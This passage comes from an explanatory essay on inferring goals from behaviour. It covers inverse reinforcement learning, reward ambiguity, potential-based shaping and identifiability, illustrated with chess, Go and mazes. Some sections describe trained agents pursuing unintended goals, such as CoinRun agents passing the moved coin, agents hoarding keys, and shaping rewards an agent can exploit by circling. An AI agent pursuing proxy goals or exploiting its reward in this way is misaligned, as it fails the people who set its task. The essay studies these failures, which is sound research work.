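Other pairs look more like real players. Each of the following would produce Morphy's 16. Qb8+ and, if the analyst extends it to other positions, every other move he would ever have made:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | Why the player gives up the queen |
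|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks ahead and usually finds a good move | It forces mate |
| Nothing | Plays a fixed move in each position | It is the fixed move here |
| To play exactly Morphy's moves, each for its own sake | Takes the largest immediate reward | It earns 1, and every other move earns 0 |
| To avoid exactly Morphy's moves | Takes the smallest immediate reward | It earns −1, and every other move earns 0 |
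| To lose | Chooses what would be best for someone with the opposite goal | It forces mate, the result this player least wants |

The player in the third row is greedy, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward of each move. This is pure reward-value conflation. The player in the last row has reversed goals and always errs. Such a player exists for any pair of a planner p and a reward function R. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two reversals cancel.

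Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the player's whole policy, meaning what the player would do in every possible position. Any game record contains far less. All five players behave identically in every position, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching more games. This problem is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified, most of which an observer can resolve by watching an optimal player in enough different environments.

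Telling a mistake from a preference also matters to anyone who wants to help the player. Suppose a coach doesn't know whether a player wants to win or lose. The coach can limit the expected loss to half of the worst possible loss by tossing a coin to decide which goal to help with. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that no policy can guarantee a lower expected loss without assumptions about how the player plans.

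A player's beliefs are another unknown. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Alice has to call or fold against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to lose to him so that he'll be in a good mood later. If she calls, she either wants money and thinks her hand is better, or wants to lose and thinks it is worse. An observer who sees only the call can rule out some combinations of belief and goal, but can't tell which goal she has or whether she thinks her hand is better.

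### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

A natural way to choose between explanations of a player's moves is to pick the simplest. "Morphy wanted to win and was good at chess" seems much simpler than a list of rewards for every move in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

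The list of rewarded moves can be short. Take a chess program that searches six moves ahead for a win. The greedy explanation of its play has to give a reward of 1 to each move the program would make. The shortest way to write this is to include the program itself and add the line "reward 1 for whatever this program plays". The explanation in which the player wants nothing also includes the program, with a line that makes it ignore the stated goal. Both explanations are at most slightly longer than the ordinary one.

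The same argument works for every player. Running a planner on a reward function that fits with it produces the player's policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The strange pairs consist of the policy plus a few instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The pair with reversed goals differs from the original by two minus signs, so it is about as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that for real people, the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the strange ones. It has to specify how large each of a person's biases is and which of their actions count as mistakes, and people disagree about this. They support this conjecture with arguments but don't prove it. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest of all. But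 if the explanations are even nearly tied, we can't use simplicity to identify the goal, and the tie between a goal and its reverse doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### The chess program that keeps its bishops

An exchange in the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post that presents the same argument, uses chess to illustrate the problem. One reader imagined a tournament for chess programs with different preferences. A bishop keeper would most like to give checkmate with both its bishops, but would rather be checkmated with both than without them. Other programs might try to capture queens or rooks. The reader thought a good program could infer such preferences from an opponent's early moves.

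The post's author asked how anyone could tell whether the bishop keeper wanted to keep its bishops or wanted to win and had a badly written scoring rule that overvalued them. Suppose one program gets a real bonus for its bishops, and another is rewarded only for winning but counts a bishop as six pawns when its search stops. Both will refuse to trade a bishop for a rook, which is worth five pawns.

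One test is a position in which giving up a bishop forces immediate checkmate. The program with the bad scoring rule should take the mate, because its search reaches the end of the game and it no longer needs to estimate anything. A program that values keeping its bishops more than winning should decline. The test works only if the analyst assumes that both programs can find a mate in one. The reader who proposed the tournament later conceded that without an assumption like this, one could call any move a mistake.

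That reader suggested a weaker assumption, that players learn. Suppose a small child has to choose between a cupcake and a cricket. The child eats the cricket the first time and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. The observer only has to assume that repeated choices drift towards what the child prefers, not that the child chose well at the start. The player who stops grabbing poisoned pawns is a similar case, and the guarantees of Abdel Sadek and colleagues depend on a precise version of this assumption.

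Learning doesn't help an observer tell a mistake from a preference if the program's scoring rule never changes. A program that overvalues its bishops by mistake will do so in the thousandth game as much as in the first, and a program whose goal is to keep them would play the same way. The theorem also applies to players that learn, since a planner could make a player drift steadily towards what they dislike. The observer has to rule that out in advance.

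### Testing assumptions about competence

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer goals. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will settle the rest. To apply this to recorded games, we have to decide which assumptions are reasonable for the players.

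Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives an example that almost everyone would judge to be a mistake rather than a preference. In 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, lost a match to the program AlphaGo. Russell points out that Lee played at least one move that guaranteed he would lose, and that AlphaGo could sometimes detect this. Lee wanted to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead to find the right move every time, so it would be wrong to infer from such a move that he wanted to lose.

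If Lee was trying to win with limited foresight, his losing moves should be more common where the refutation is many moves deep than where it is obvious, and rarer when he has more time. An analyst can check both predictions. If he had instead wanted to lose and was skilled at losing, he could have lost much sooner and would hardly have won the fourth game of the match.

In the chess results of Jacob and colleagues, ordinary players have larger estimated budgets in slower games, as expected. If these players wanted to lose, thinking longer would be making them worse at losing. The theorem allows this because a planner can be any rule. But real players have to find moves through search, memory and attention, and no known process makes people reliably achieve the opposite of what they want, with more success the harder they try.

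Russell treats the problem as one for psychology and neuroscience as well as AI, because an observer needs to know how people think before inferring their preferences from their moves. Experiments can supply some of that knowledge. In four-in-a-row and the new board games, researchers told people what counted as winning and then studied how they played. An analyst can take a planning model from such experiments and apply it to a player whose goal is unknown. This still assumes that the participants tried to win, which the researchers could encourage but not observe.

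## Changing the position to separate goals that predict the same moves

Even an analyst who knew exactly how a player plans could fail to identify what the player wants. If a chess program never makes a mistake and we know its move in every position, we can tell which option is best for the program but not by how much, so a win could be worth 1 or 1,000. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward function that leave perfect play in a given task the same. Some of these changes only alter the units, while others seem to add a goal, such as winning material, without changing any moves.

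### A material bonus that changes no moves

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the extra rewards that designers add to help a program learn. They give each position s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay a bonus for moving from s to the next position s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the formula behind potential-based shaping, and adding the bonus never changes which moves are best. In chess, let the potential be White's lead in material, counted in pawns, and let γ be 1. White then gains 3 for winning a knight and loses 9 for losing a queen. The potential has to be 0 once the game is over, so the last move cancels whatever lead White has built up. From position s₀ to the end of the game, the bonuses add up to:

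[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total depends only on the current position. At the start of a game, when material is level, the total is 0. If White is two pawns up, it is −2 for every possible continuation. The value of each move changes by the same amount, so the best move stays the best. A noisily rational player's move probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between values.

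Morphy was one pawn down when he offered his queen, and the bonus would have paid him as follows:

| Move | White's lead afterwards | Bonus to White |
|---|---|---|
| 16. Qb8+ | −1 | 0 |
| 16... Nxb8 | −10 | −9 |
| 17. Rd8# | counted as 0 | +10 |

The total is +1, and it would have been +1 however Morphy had finished the game. So a reward function that includes this bonus explains his moves exactly as well as one that rewards only winning. An analyst who read only the middle row would think he wanted to avoid losing his queen.

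Without the cancellation at the end, the bonuses would add up to White's final lead minus the current lead, which is −9 for the queen sacrifice. A player who cared about this total as well as the result might keep the queen and look for a slower win.

A bonus for every capture can change the best move for the same reason. White gains points for each piece taken, loses none for pieces lost, and keeps the total at the end. On move 16, Morphy could have exchanged queens with Qxe6+. Under the material bonus, he would have gained 9 points and lost them when Black recaptured. Under the capture bonus, he would have kept them, while the queen sacrifice and checkmate would have earned him nothing extra. Even a player who valued winning far more than captures might put off an easy checkmate to take a few more pieces. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer,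 whose rewards for getting the ball can outweigh its reward for scoring.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a numerical example of the circling cyclist problem. The rider loses 1 point for every step and gains a bonus of 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, and the rider can repeat them for ever. If the rider loses a further 3 points for stepping back, the pair totals −2, the same as two steps with no bonus.

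Potential-based shaping preserves the best moves under any rules, so no changed position can reveal it. This limitation matters less for people, because someone who enjoys winning material doesn't normally have to give the enjoyment back when the game ends. Such a person is more like a player with the capture bonus, and some positions would reveal the difference in goals.

The ambiguity does more harm when an analyst attaches the bonus to moves instead of to changes in the position. In the dungeon, a reward function that rewards each step towards the key can fit the record while the door is locked, but it predicts the wrong moves once the door is open. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions which fit the same behaviour can make different predictions once the consequences of moves change.

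### Does it hold with an opponent?

The 1999 proof concerns a single player. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends it to games with any number of players, and shows that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The material bonus changes White's total by −Φ(s₀) whatever White and Black do, so it can't make one strategy more attractive than another. The same argument applies to Black, who can have a different potential.

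Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. If a bonus depends on the change of position but doesn't have this form, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

The potential must depend on the position and not on the other player's actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what happens otherwise. Two players get 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each does better by defecting. If each player also cares about the other's result and so receives the sum of both payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Both then do better by cooperating, so this is a different game with a different solution.

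### Positions in which two goals disagree

To test whether someone likes capturing pieces for its own sake, an analyst needs positions where capturing isn't simply the way to win. Suppose a player has two moves, one of which captures a piece. A win is worth 1, α is 4, and a player who likes captures gets an extra 0.5 for capturing.

| Position | Chance of capturing, only wants to win | Chance of capturing, likes captures | Positions needed for 20 to 1 |
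|---|---|---|---|
| Only the capture wins | 0.98 | 1.00 | about 280 |
| Both moves win | 0.50 | 0.88 | about 9 |
| Only the other move wins | 0.02 | 0.12 | about 23 |

The last column gives the average number of such positions needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a player likes captures, when the player does. Most captures in ordinary games resemble the first row, so even a long record can provide little evidence of whether a player likes captures.

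A mild preference is best tested in a position the player wins either way, because indulging the preference doesn't jeopardize the win. A stronger preference takes fewer choices to detect when it conflicts with winning. If the capture were worth 2 instead of 0.5, the player would choose it in the third position 98% of the time, and one such choice would give odds of 55 to 1.

The test works only if the player knows that both moves win. Someone who takes a queen instead of starting a five-move mating sequence may be guarding against a miscalculation. A cleaner test, like the one for the bishop keeper, offers a checkmate in one move.

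AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 included choices of this kind. In the second game, AlphaGo made a late move that commentators called a mistake because it gave up points for nothing. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who wrote about each game during the match, thought that AlphaGo's search might have missed something or that the move might have made the win more certain. He preferred the second explanation because AlphaGo went on to win and programs of its type are strongest near the end of a game.

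In his example, one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and another wins by 10 points 80% of the time. A program that maximizes its chance of winning plays the first. If every loss is by 1 point, the expected margins are 0.8 and 7.8, so a program that maximizes its expected margin plays the second. Giving up points while ahead is therefore evidence against playing for margin.

AlphaGo also gave up points in the fourth game, after it had fallen behind. Irpan thought it was playing moves that relied on unlikely replies, because safe moves would only have led to a narrower defeat. That also fits a program that ignores the margin, though he regarded any explanation of that collapse as guesswork. We can check the inference that AlphaGo ignored the margin, because its designers scored games only as won or lost. A human Go player might give up points for the same reason, but we would have no scoring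 rule to look up.

### What a second environment can settle

Theorists have worked out when changes like these are enough to identify a reward function. They call a game without its rewards an environment, which consists of the positions, the moves and what each move leads to.

Suppose a dungeon has two levers. The left one opens a treasure room and the right one opens an empty room, and a player pulls the left lever 88% of the time. The player may want the treasure or may just like the left lever. Now someone swaps the wires, and the player pulls the left lever only 27% of the time. If α is 1, the logarithm of the odds was 2 before the swap and is −1 after it. Let L be how much more the player likes pulling the left lever for its own sake, and T how much more the treasure room is worth:

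L + T = 2 and L − T = −1

So L is 0.5 and T is 1.5. The player mainly wants the treasure but also slightly likes the left lever. If the analyst had repainted the walls instead of swapping the wires, the second equation would only have repeated the first.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how precisely an experimenter could identify a player's rewards if free to choose the environments. They assume that the player always chooses optimally and that rewards depend on positions. Some ambiguity remains whatever the experimenter does, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes behaviour. Complete indifference can also explain any behaviour, since an indifferent player might do anything.

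Everything else can be determined quickly. To find the player's favourite position, the experimenter arranges the positions in pairs and lets the player either stay in one or move to the other. One experiment can test every pair, so each round halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the least favourite. For each remaining position, the player then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the favourite or the least favourite. The odds at which the player switches give the position's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For 64 positions and an accuracy of 1%, this takes about 19 experiments, with 6 for the favourite, 6 for the least favourite and 7 for the odds.

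Nobody can set up such gambles on a chessboard, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze. In their example, a player walks to square x by a route that passes through square y. The player may want only x or may also want y. With the walls rearranged, the player goes to y instead if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. This choice shows that y has its own reward and gives some idea of its size. In simulations with 100 squares and a top reward of 10, even the best of more than a thousand analyses based on a single maze had an error of over 5.

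Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow for noise in the player's choices. They assume that the analyst knows α and the probability of every move in every position. Even then, an analyst can choose any value function V for a given environment, and exactly one reward function will fit it:

r(position, move) = (1/α) × log P(move | position) + V(position) − γ × expected V(next position)

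A single environment therefore leaves one free number for each position. Setting V to 0 everywhere and α to 1 gives the reward function in which every move is an end in itself.

A second environment gives another formula for the same rewards, with different move probabilities and a different value function. Setting the two formulas equal usually leaves far fewer possibilities. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards are then identifiable, up to a constant, if the two environments are value-distinguishing. This means that the equation

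w(s) − γ × expected w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × expected w̃(s′)

can hold for every position and move only if w or w̃ is the same for all positions. The left side uses the first environment's rules and discount factor, and the right side uses the second's. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true rewards into the same false ones.

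Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. They write the equations as a matrix with one row for each combination of position and move, and two columns for each position. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns, which leaves only one number free. In a grid of 100 squares, watching a player first with moves going astray 40% of the time and then with 20% was enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. Watching two players with different discount factors in the same grid also worked.

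Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the analyst uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for games with a feature that changes by itself, such as the wind. A player may love strong wind, but if no move affects the wind, the analyst can't learn this from the player's moves. The analyst may still be able to predict those moves. In a windy grid with 400 states, observing four players under different wind patterns was enough to predict optimal play under any other pattern.

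A similar problem can arise without any outside feature. Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right every turn. It alternates between light and dark squares whatever the player does, so a preference for dark squares never affects the player's choice of move. If the piece may also stay where it is, the player's choices can reveal that preference.

Sometimes one environment is enough, because the approaching end of the game changes what each move can lead to. A player who picks up a key on the last turn, with no time left to use it, probably wants the key itself. Cao and colleagues show that watching a player with different numbers of turns left can identify the rewards up to a constant, provided that the rewards don't change over time, the reward at the end is known and there is enough variety in the routes a player can take.

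Instead of using a second environment, economists often assume that they know the reward of one anchor action in each position, as Rawat and Rust explain. In a video game, the anchor might be quitting, with a reward of 0. The move probabilities then determine all the other rewards. But if some players enjoy quitting while they are ahead, the model can fit their behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards and the wrong predictions for a changed game.

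All these results depend on knowing what the player thinks each move will do. Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that none of the three standard models of behaviour is robust to an error about the rules or the discount factor. Suppose the player with the levers doesn't notice that the wires have been swapped and keeps pulling the left lever 88% of the time. The equations then give L = 2 and T = 0, so a treasure hunter looks like someone who cares only about the lever. The results also assume that we know how the player chooses moves, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a freely chosen planner can explain any behaviour in any number of environments.

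### Removing an obstacle and moving a coin

Psychologists have used a changed position to study how infants interpret detours. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation of a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The small circle then either jumped as before or went straight to the larger one.

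Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. A comparison group that had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference. In a follow-up by Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), 9-month-olds also seemed to expect the direct path, but 6-month-olds did not.

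While the barrier was there, the small circle could have been jumping either to reach the larger circle or for the sake of jumping. The infants' surprise suggests that they had seen the jump as a means. Like the dots in Baker and colleagues' mazes, the circle had no goal, so the experiment tests how observers interpret movement. The same design would work equally well with players, and how they responded to the missing barrier would be evidence of what they want.

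Langosco, Koch and colleagues applied this kind of test to trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere after training, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way.

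The training levels could not have revealed this, because the coin and the end of the level were in the same place. An agent pursuing either one was equally likely to produce each run, so more runs would not have helped. The changed levels are much more informative. Suppose an agent that pursues coins misses one within easy reach in 5% of levels, and an agent that heads for the end misses one in 60%. Each miss then multiplies the odds that the agent is heading for the end by 12, and three misses multiply them by 1,728.

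If an agent runs past the moved coin, that rules out the coin as its goal but doesn't fully identify what the goal is. The agent might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it might have learned to go right. Separating these explanations would take another change, such as a level that ends on the left.

In another of their games, which resembles the dungeon, agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. The surplus showed that the agents were treating keys, a means of opening chests, as if they were an end.

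The later paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. The researchers found that it pursued several goals depending on the circumstances. They also identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. If an agent goes for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, testing it on only a few changed mazes may wrongly suggest that it has a single goal.

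Other researchers have looked for ways to prevent the failure. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) presented an agent that went for the moved coin without receiving any new information about rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on levels chosen to expose how far they fell short of the best possible play. Those agents were more likely to pursue the intended goal in new levels. Neither paper offers a way to identify the goals of a player whose training is over.

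### Changing the rules of chess

A chess player's liking for a piece is hard to separate from the piece's usefulness, but a rule change can alter the usefulness without changing how the piece looks. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had a chess program teach itself nine variants of the game and estimated what the pieces were worth in each. In ordinary chess, a knight was worth about three pawns and a queen about nine and a half. In a variant where pawns are more useful because they can also move sideways, a knight was worth about two pawns and a queen about six.

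Suppose a player can trade a knight for two pawns. In ordinary chess the trade loses about a pawn, so refusing it doesn't suggest that the player likes knights. In the variant the trade is roughly even, so a player who keeps refusing it may like having knights or may still be using the old values out of habit. Giving the player time to learn the variant helps distinguish the two, because a habit should fade with practice and a real preference should last longer.

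In antichess, captures are compulsory and a player wins by losing all their pieces. Someone who plays ordinary chess to win will try to give away the queen in antichess, but someone who plays because they enjoy having a powerful army may not enjoy antichess. However, antichess also changes which positions count as wins, and the identification theorems require the same reward function in both environments. The analyst therefore has to assume that the player wants to win under whatever rules apply, which is part of what the test was supposed to establish.

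### Where changed positions come from

An analyst can look for suitable positions in existing records, create them, or use a model to predict what the player would have done.

| Source | What the analyst observes | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cases in existing records | Real choices in similar positions | Nothing else that matters is different | A hidden difference explains the choice |
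| Designed levels or positions | Real choices after a known change | The player understands the change and keeps the same goals | The player misunderstands it or treats it as a puzzle |
| Answers from a model | No choice, only a prediction | The model still works outside the record | Models that fit the record equally well disagree |

Large collections of games contain many useful comparisons. To find out whether a player likes captures, an analyst could collect every position in which that player could either give checkmate at once or take a queen. The player made these choices in real games, without knowing about the test. But a player who took the queen may have had two seconds left and missed the checkmate. Closely matched positions are also rare after the opening, and players who steer towards positions they like don't provide a random sample of positions.

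A designed position lets the analyst control what changes, but its unfamiliarity can also change how someone plays. People solving a chess puzzle know that there is a solution and often look for a sacrifice, so their answers may exaggerate how often they would sacrifice in a game. A program that has never seen a coin in the middle of a level may not recognize it as the thing it was pursuing. Before drawing conclusions about the program's goal, the analyst should check that it can find and reach the coin when nothing else attracts it. This method also needs a living player or a working program, so it can't be used to study Morphy, who died in 1884.

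A model trained on Morphy's games could suggest a move for any position, even one he never faced. That move would be the model's prediction rather than Morphy's choice, so counting it as evidence would count the model's assumptions twice. Suppose two models of the dungeon player each predict 90% of the recorded steps, one by rewarding keys and the other by rewarding treasure, but they predict different moves when the door is open. Running either model a thousand times would add no evidence about the player beyond what is in the log. The difference between their predictions is useful mainly because it identifies a position worth testing.

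Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning uses predictions in a more limited way. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain doctors' decisions from medical records, where they couldn't experiment with new treatments. Their method estimates what would have happened to a patient under each available treatment, then looks for the weights on those outcomes, such as a smaller tumour or fewer side effects, that best explain the doctors' choices.

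This method takes the player's real choices and uses a model only to predict what would have happened under the alternatives. In chess the rules determine the position after each legal move, so a model would mainly predict how opponents would have replied. The method assumes that the record includes everything that affected both the choice and the outcome, and that each option had some chance of being chosen in similar circumstances. A chess record can easily break the first assumption. Suppose a player only tries a risky gambit against opponents who look tired, and the record doesn't show who looked tired. The gambit will score well in the record, and the model will overestimate how well it would have done against other opponents. When the player avoids it against a fresh opponent, the analyst may mistake good judgement for a dislike of gambits.

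## Moves that depend on the opponent

A player who saves a risky gambit for tired opponents is judging it by how those opponents will answer. A trap also depends on the answer, since it gains a lot if the opponent overlooks its point but leaves the player worse off if they find the right reply.

Suppose a trap scores 0.9 on average if the opponent errs and 0.2 if not, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A quiet move scores 0.5 either way. If the opponent errs with probability p, the trap's expected score is:

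0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

This is more than 0.5 when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The trap is therefore a good move against a beginner who errs 70% of the time but a poor one against a master who errs 10% of the time.

An observer who assumes the opponent always replies perfectly will value the trap at 0.2 in every game and may conclude that the player likes risk. The table compares a player who only wants to win with one who gets an extra 0.5 from setting a trap. Both players are noisily rational, with α = 4.

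| How often the opponent errs | Trap's expected score | Chance of a trap, only wants to win | Chance of a trap, likes risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| 10% (master) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 70% (beginner) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.4 |

If a player sets traps for five beginners, an observer who starts with even odds and assumes they reply perfectly will put the odds at 235 to 1 that the player likes risk. With the beginners' correct error rate, the odds are only 5 to 1. If the player then chooses the quiet move against five masters, the odds become about 36 to 1 that the player only wants to win.

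The relevant error rate is the one the player expected. Someone who sets traps for masters may like risk, or may simply underestimate masters.

### Perfect play and human play

The value of a position depends on who will play the rest of the game. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) compare a position's value under perfect play with its value under human play, which is the expected result if people of a given strength continue from there. They used Stockfish to estimate the value under perfect play. For human play, they fine-tuned an existing Leela network on 256 million positions from fast Lichess games, spread evenly over ratings from 400 to 2800. Given a position and a rating, the network predicts the player's next move and the chances of a win, draw or loss.

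The researchers wanted to know which move an assistant should suggest to someone who will then play on alone. In theory, the best suggestion is the move with the highest value under human play. To test this, they took 100,000 positions at each of five ratings and tried three moves in each: the one the person had played, Stockfish's choice, and the move with the highest value under human play. The network then played 64 games from each resulting position.

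The human-value move won most often at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's choice was over 2% for players rated 800 but around 0.3% for players rated 2400, whose play is closer to perfect. In another simulation, where the assistant could step in repeatedly, Stockfish's suggestions became better once the assistant chose more than about half of the moves for an 800-rated player, or 5% for a 2400-rated player.

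These simulations are biased towards the human-value move, because the same network chose it and played out the games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore also tested 20 people in 600 games. They picked positions in which the simulations gave the human-value move a lead of at least 20%, made one of the three moves, and had the person play on against the network. Among players rated below 2000, the human-value move did significantly better than both alternatives, and at the lowest ratings it beat Stockfish's choice by more than 35%. At the highest ratings the two did equally well, so the simulations had underestimated how well strong players could do with Stockfish's moves.

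An analyst who scores a club player's moves with Stockfish may therefore mistake a practical choice for a matter of taste. A move that Stockfish rates poorly may set problems the opponent is unlikely to solve, or lead to a position the player finds easy to handle. The study doesn't show how often people choose moves for these reasons, because it tested advice and did not try to infer goals.

### Inferring rewards when both players adapt

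Single-player inverse reinforcement learning can treat the opponent as part of the environment if the analyst knows how the opponent replies. But if the players are adjusting to each other, the analyst must assume where the adjusting ends, usually at a Nash equilibrium.

Much of the work on competitive games covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) assumes that both players use minimax strategies, which give each player the best result they can guarantee against any opponent. The method starts with a prior over rewards and finds the most probable reward function under which the observed strategies are minimax.

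In a test on a simplified game of soccer, the results depended heavily on the prior. An agent that used the learned rewards had no chance of winning with the weakest priors, but with the strongest, the learned rewards were essentially as good as the true ones. Correctly describing which rewards tend to be high or low together mattered more than getting the prior's average right.

Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, point out that hardly anyone believes Go players reach a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm computes equilibrium strategies for its current guess at the rewards and measures how far the recorded players fall short of them. It then adjusts the rewards to narrow the gap, and repeats. This method no longer requires perfect play, but it still assumes that the players played fairly well.

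Another approach builds the mistakes into the equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player is noisily rational and responds to the other's actual mixture of moves, mistakes included. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out when such play reveals the payoffs of a zero-sum game. If one player has m moves and the other has n, the frequencies of their moves provide m + n − 2 equations. If d unknown numbers determine the payoffs, the analyst can recover them all if and only if d of the equations are linearly independent.

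Rock-paper-scissors shows why counting equations isn't enough. Suppose winning with rock, paper or scissors may be worth different amounts. There are 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 equations for the three unknowns, but the game is the same for both players, so two of the equations repeat the other two. If both players choose each option a third of the time, the three amounts must be equal, but they could all be 1 or all be 1,000, because every option has an expected payoff of 0 in both cases. An analyst who knows one of the amounts can work out the other two.

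When more than one set of payoffs fits the recorded games, Liao and colleagues' method estimates all the sets that fit. Recording four times as many games roughly halves the error in that estimate but doesn't narrow it to a single answer.

### Why many rewards fit one equilibrium

An equilibrium shows what the players do when neither has a reason to change, but not what they would want if the other player did something different. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

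An analyst who only ever sees two hunters hunt stag together can infer that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, but their rewards for hunting hare together could be anything. If the analyst sets those rewards to −1, the learned rewards explain every observed hunt but rule out hunting hare together as an equilibrium, even though it is one in the real game.

Noisy play helps the analyst because each hunter sometimes chooses hare. Freihaut and Ramponi consider hunters who choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. They assume the analyst knows how noisy each hunter is and that both hunters have the same payoffs. The analyst can then work out that stag is better by about 3 when the partner hunts stag, and hare is better by about 1 when the partner hunts hare. The four payoffs themselves remain unknown.

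Rewards are generally harder to infer when they depend on both players' moves, because each player's choices reveal only an average over what the other might do. Freihaut and Ramponi show that if each reward in a zero-sum game is the sum of one part for each player's move, the rewards can be identified up to a constant under conditions like those for a single player. A fixed bonus for sacrificing would have this form, but a bonus for outguessing the opponent would not, because it depends on how the two moves combine.

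The zero-sum assumption makes unusual tastes hard to identify. If White enjoys sacrificing a knight, Black doesn't suffer by the same amount. A method that requires the two players' rewards to sum to zero has to attribute the sacrifice to something else, such as White's belief that it wins.

### Inferring how players reason about each other

Real players often don't reach an equilibrium because they misjudge how much the other player has thought about them. Suppose White leaves a pawn unprotected and Black doesn't take it. Black may not have wanted the pawn and never considered why White left it, or may have reasoned that it was bait.

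Level-k models describe how players reason about their opponents. A level-0 player ignores how others will respond. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses a good reply, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. A player's level is different from how far they look ahead, since someone who calculates ten moves ahead may still assume that the opponent will fall for a trap.

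*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) presents an algorithm that infers the players' levels and rewards together. The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and computes how a player at each level would act. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate each player's level from the recorded moves, then changes the rewards to make those moves more probable. It repeats these steps until the rewards settle.

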